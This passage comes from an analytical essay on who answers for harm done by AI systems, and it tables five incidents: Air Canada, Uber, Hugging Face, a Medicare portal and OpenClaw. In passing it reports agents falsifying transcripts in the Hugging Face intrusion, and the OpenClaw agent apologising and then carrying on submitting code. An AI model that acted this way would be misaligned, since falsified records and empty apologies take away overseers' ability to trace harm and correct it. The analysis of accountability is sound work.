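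The agent was the only visible party, so it answered to the open-source community, which became the forum. It posted an apology, then immediately went on submitting code to other projects. By the maintainer's estimate, about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. This is the clearest real example of a system answering in place of a human. It went badly because the apology contained no enforceable commitment and its readers couldn't tell whom else to ask.

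The researchers detected 17 of their 20 conditions in this case and say that accountability can't be achieved under them "regardless of effort". That claim is too strong. A volunteer can't hold an unknown operator to account, but a hosting company could remove that obstacle by requiring operators to register. The researchers concede much of this when they place their conditions on a scale. Existing measures can address some of them, and new rules would address most. The hardest to address is the inability of AI systems to experience punishment or remorse, which rules out a particular kind of answer from the machine but leaves the people behind it fully answerable.

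### What each kind of evidence can establish

Interviews can reveal problems that never become incidents. For example, no court case would have shown that engineers haven't heard of a standard, because nobody sues over that. Interviewees can also describe pressures that companies leave out of their reports. But they can be wrong about causes, and may be more willing to criticise other firms than their own. The researchers found these 27 interviewees through LinkedIn and personal contacts, and didn't originally ask them whether accountability was impossible. The interviews therefore show that experienced people recognise these problems, but not how often the problems occur or whether they can be solved.

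Incidents are better than interviews for testing a claim that accountability is impossible, because one success refutes it. Moffatt, for example, got an answer and compensation from a company even though nobody involved in the case could explain its chatbot. Incidents also leave dated documents, so readers don't have to rely on anyone's memory.

Selection weakens these four cases as evidence, because each became public only when somebody had a reason to publicise it: a customer sued, a pedestrian died, Hugging Face announced an intrusion, and OpenAI sent an email. Kwon's company has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and METR has documented 44 cases of misbehaviour by agents from major developers. Most of those never led to a hearing. Publicised cases probably overstate how often anyone answers for harm, because undiscovered harm isn't reported.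 They may also understate it, because companies that quietly refund their customers don't make the news either. Four cases are too few to show which bias is larger.

In both the interviews and the incidents, accountability mostly broke down among people. The table compares the cases with the four minimum conditions identified earlier.

| Case | Could the victim trace an owner? | Was there evidence the answering party couldn't alter? | Did a consequence follow? | Could a human have refused? | Where the main lack lay |
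|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | Yes | Yes, the customer's screenshot | Yes, C$812.02 | Yes, the airline | Nowhere; the chatbot gave no account, but nobody needed one |
| Uber | Yes | Largely; police had the video, Uber supplied the car's data | A conviction for the driver, a settlement by the firm | Yes, the driver and her managers | Human side: no criminal penalty for those who set the conditions |
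| Hugging Face | Not for at least four days | Partly; agents falsified some transcripts, and OpenAI controlled access | Measures that OpenAI chose | Yes, but the warnings didn't lead anyone to stop | Both sides |
| Medicare portal | Only after OpenAI's email | OpenAI held most of it | Public criticism; new rules for future cases | Yes, OpenAI | Human side: late notice, no penalty in force |
| OpenClaw | Not for over a week | Yes, public posts | No legal remedy | Yes, the operator | Both sides: a hidden operator, and an agent that apologised and carried on |

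In every row, some human could have refused earlier, if only by not running the system. That condition is so easy to meet that it hardly distinguishes good arrangements from bad ones. The consequences vary far more. Air Canada's were modest but certain, while in the Uber case they fell more reliably on the driver than on the firm.

The Medicare case also shows that someone entitled to demand an explanation must first find out that something happened, a condition missing from the earlier lists. For 83 days OpenAI had the duties of a traceable owner, a record and plenty of people able to act, but no outside forum could demand an explanation because none knew of the incident. In the payment case the supplier needs no notice from the company, since a supplier who is owed €40,000 will complain. If the agent had instead sent the supplier's price list to a competitor, the supplier might never have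 noticed, and only the company could have told it.
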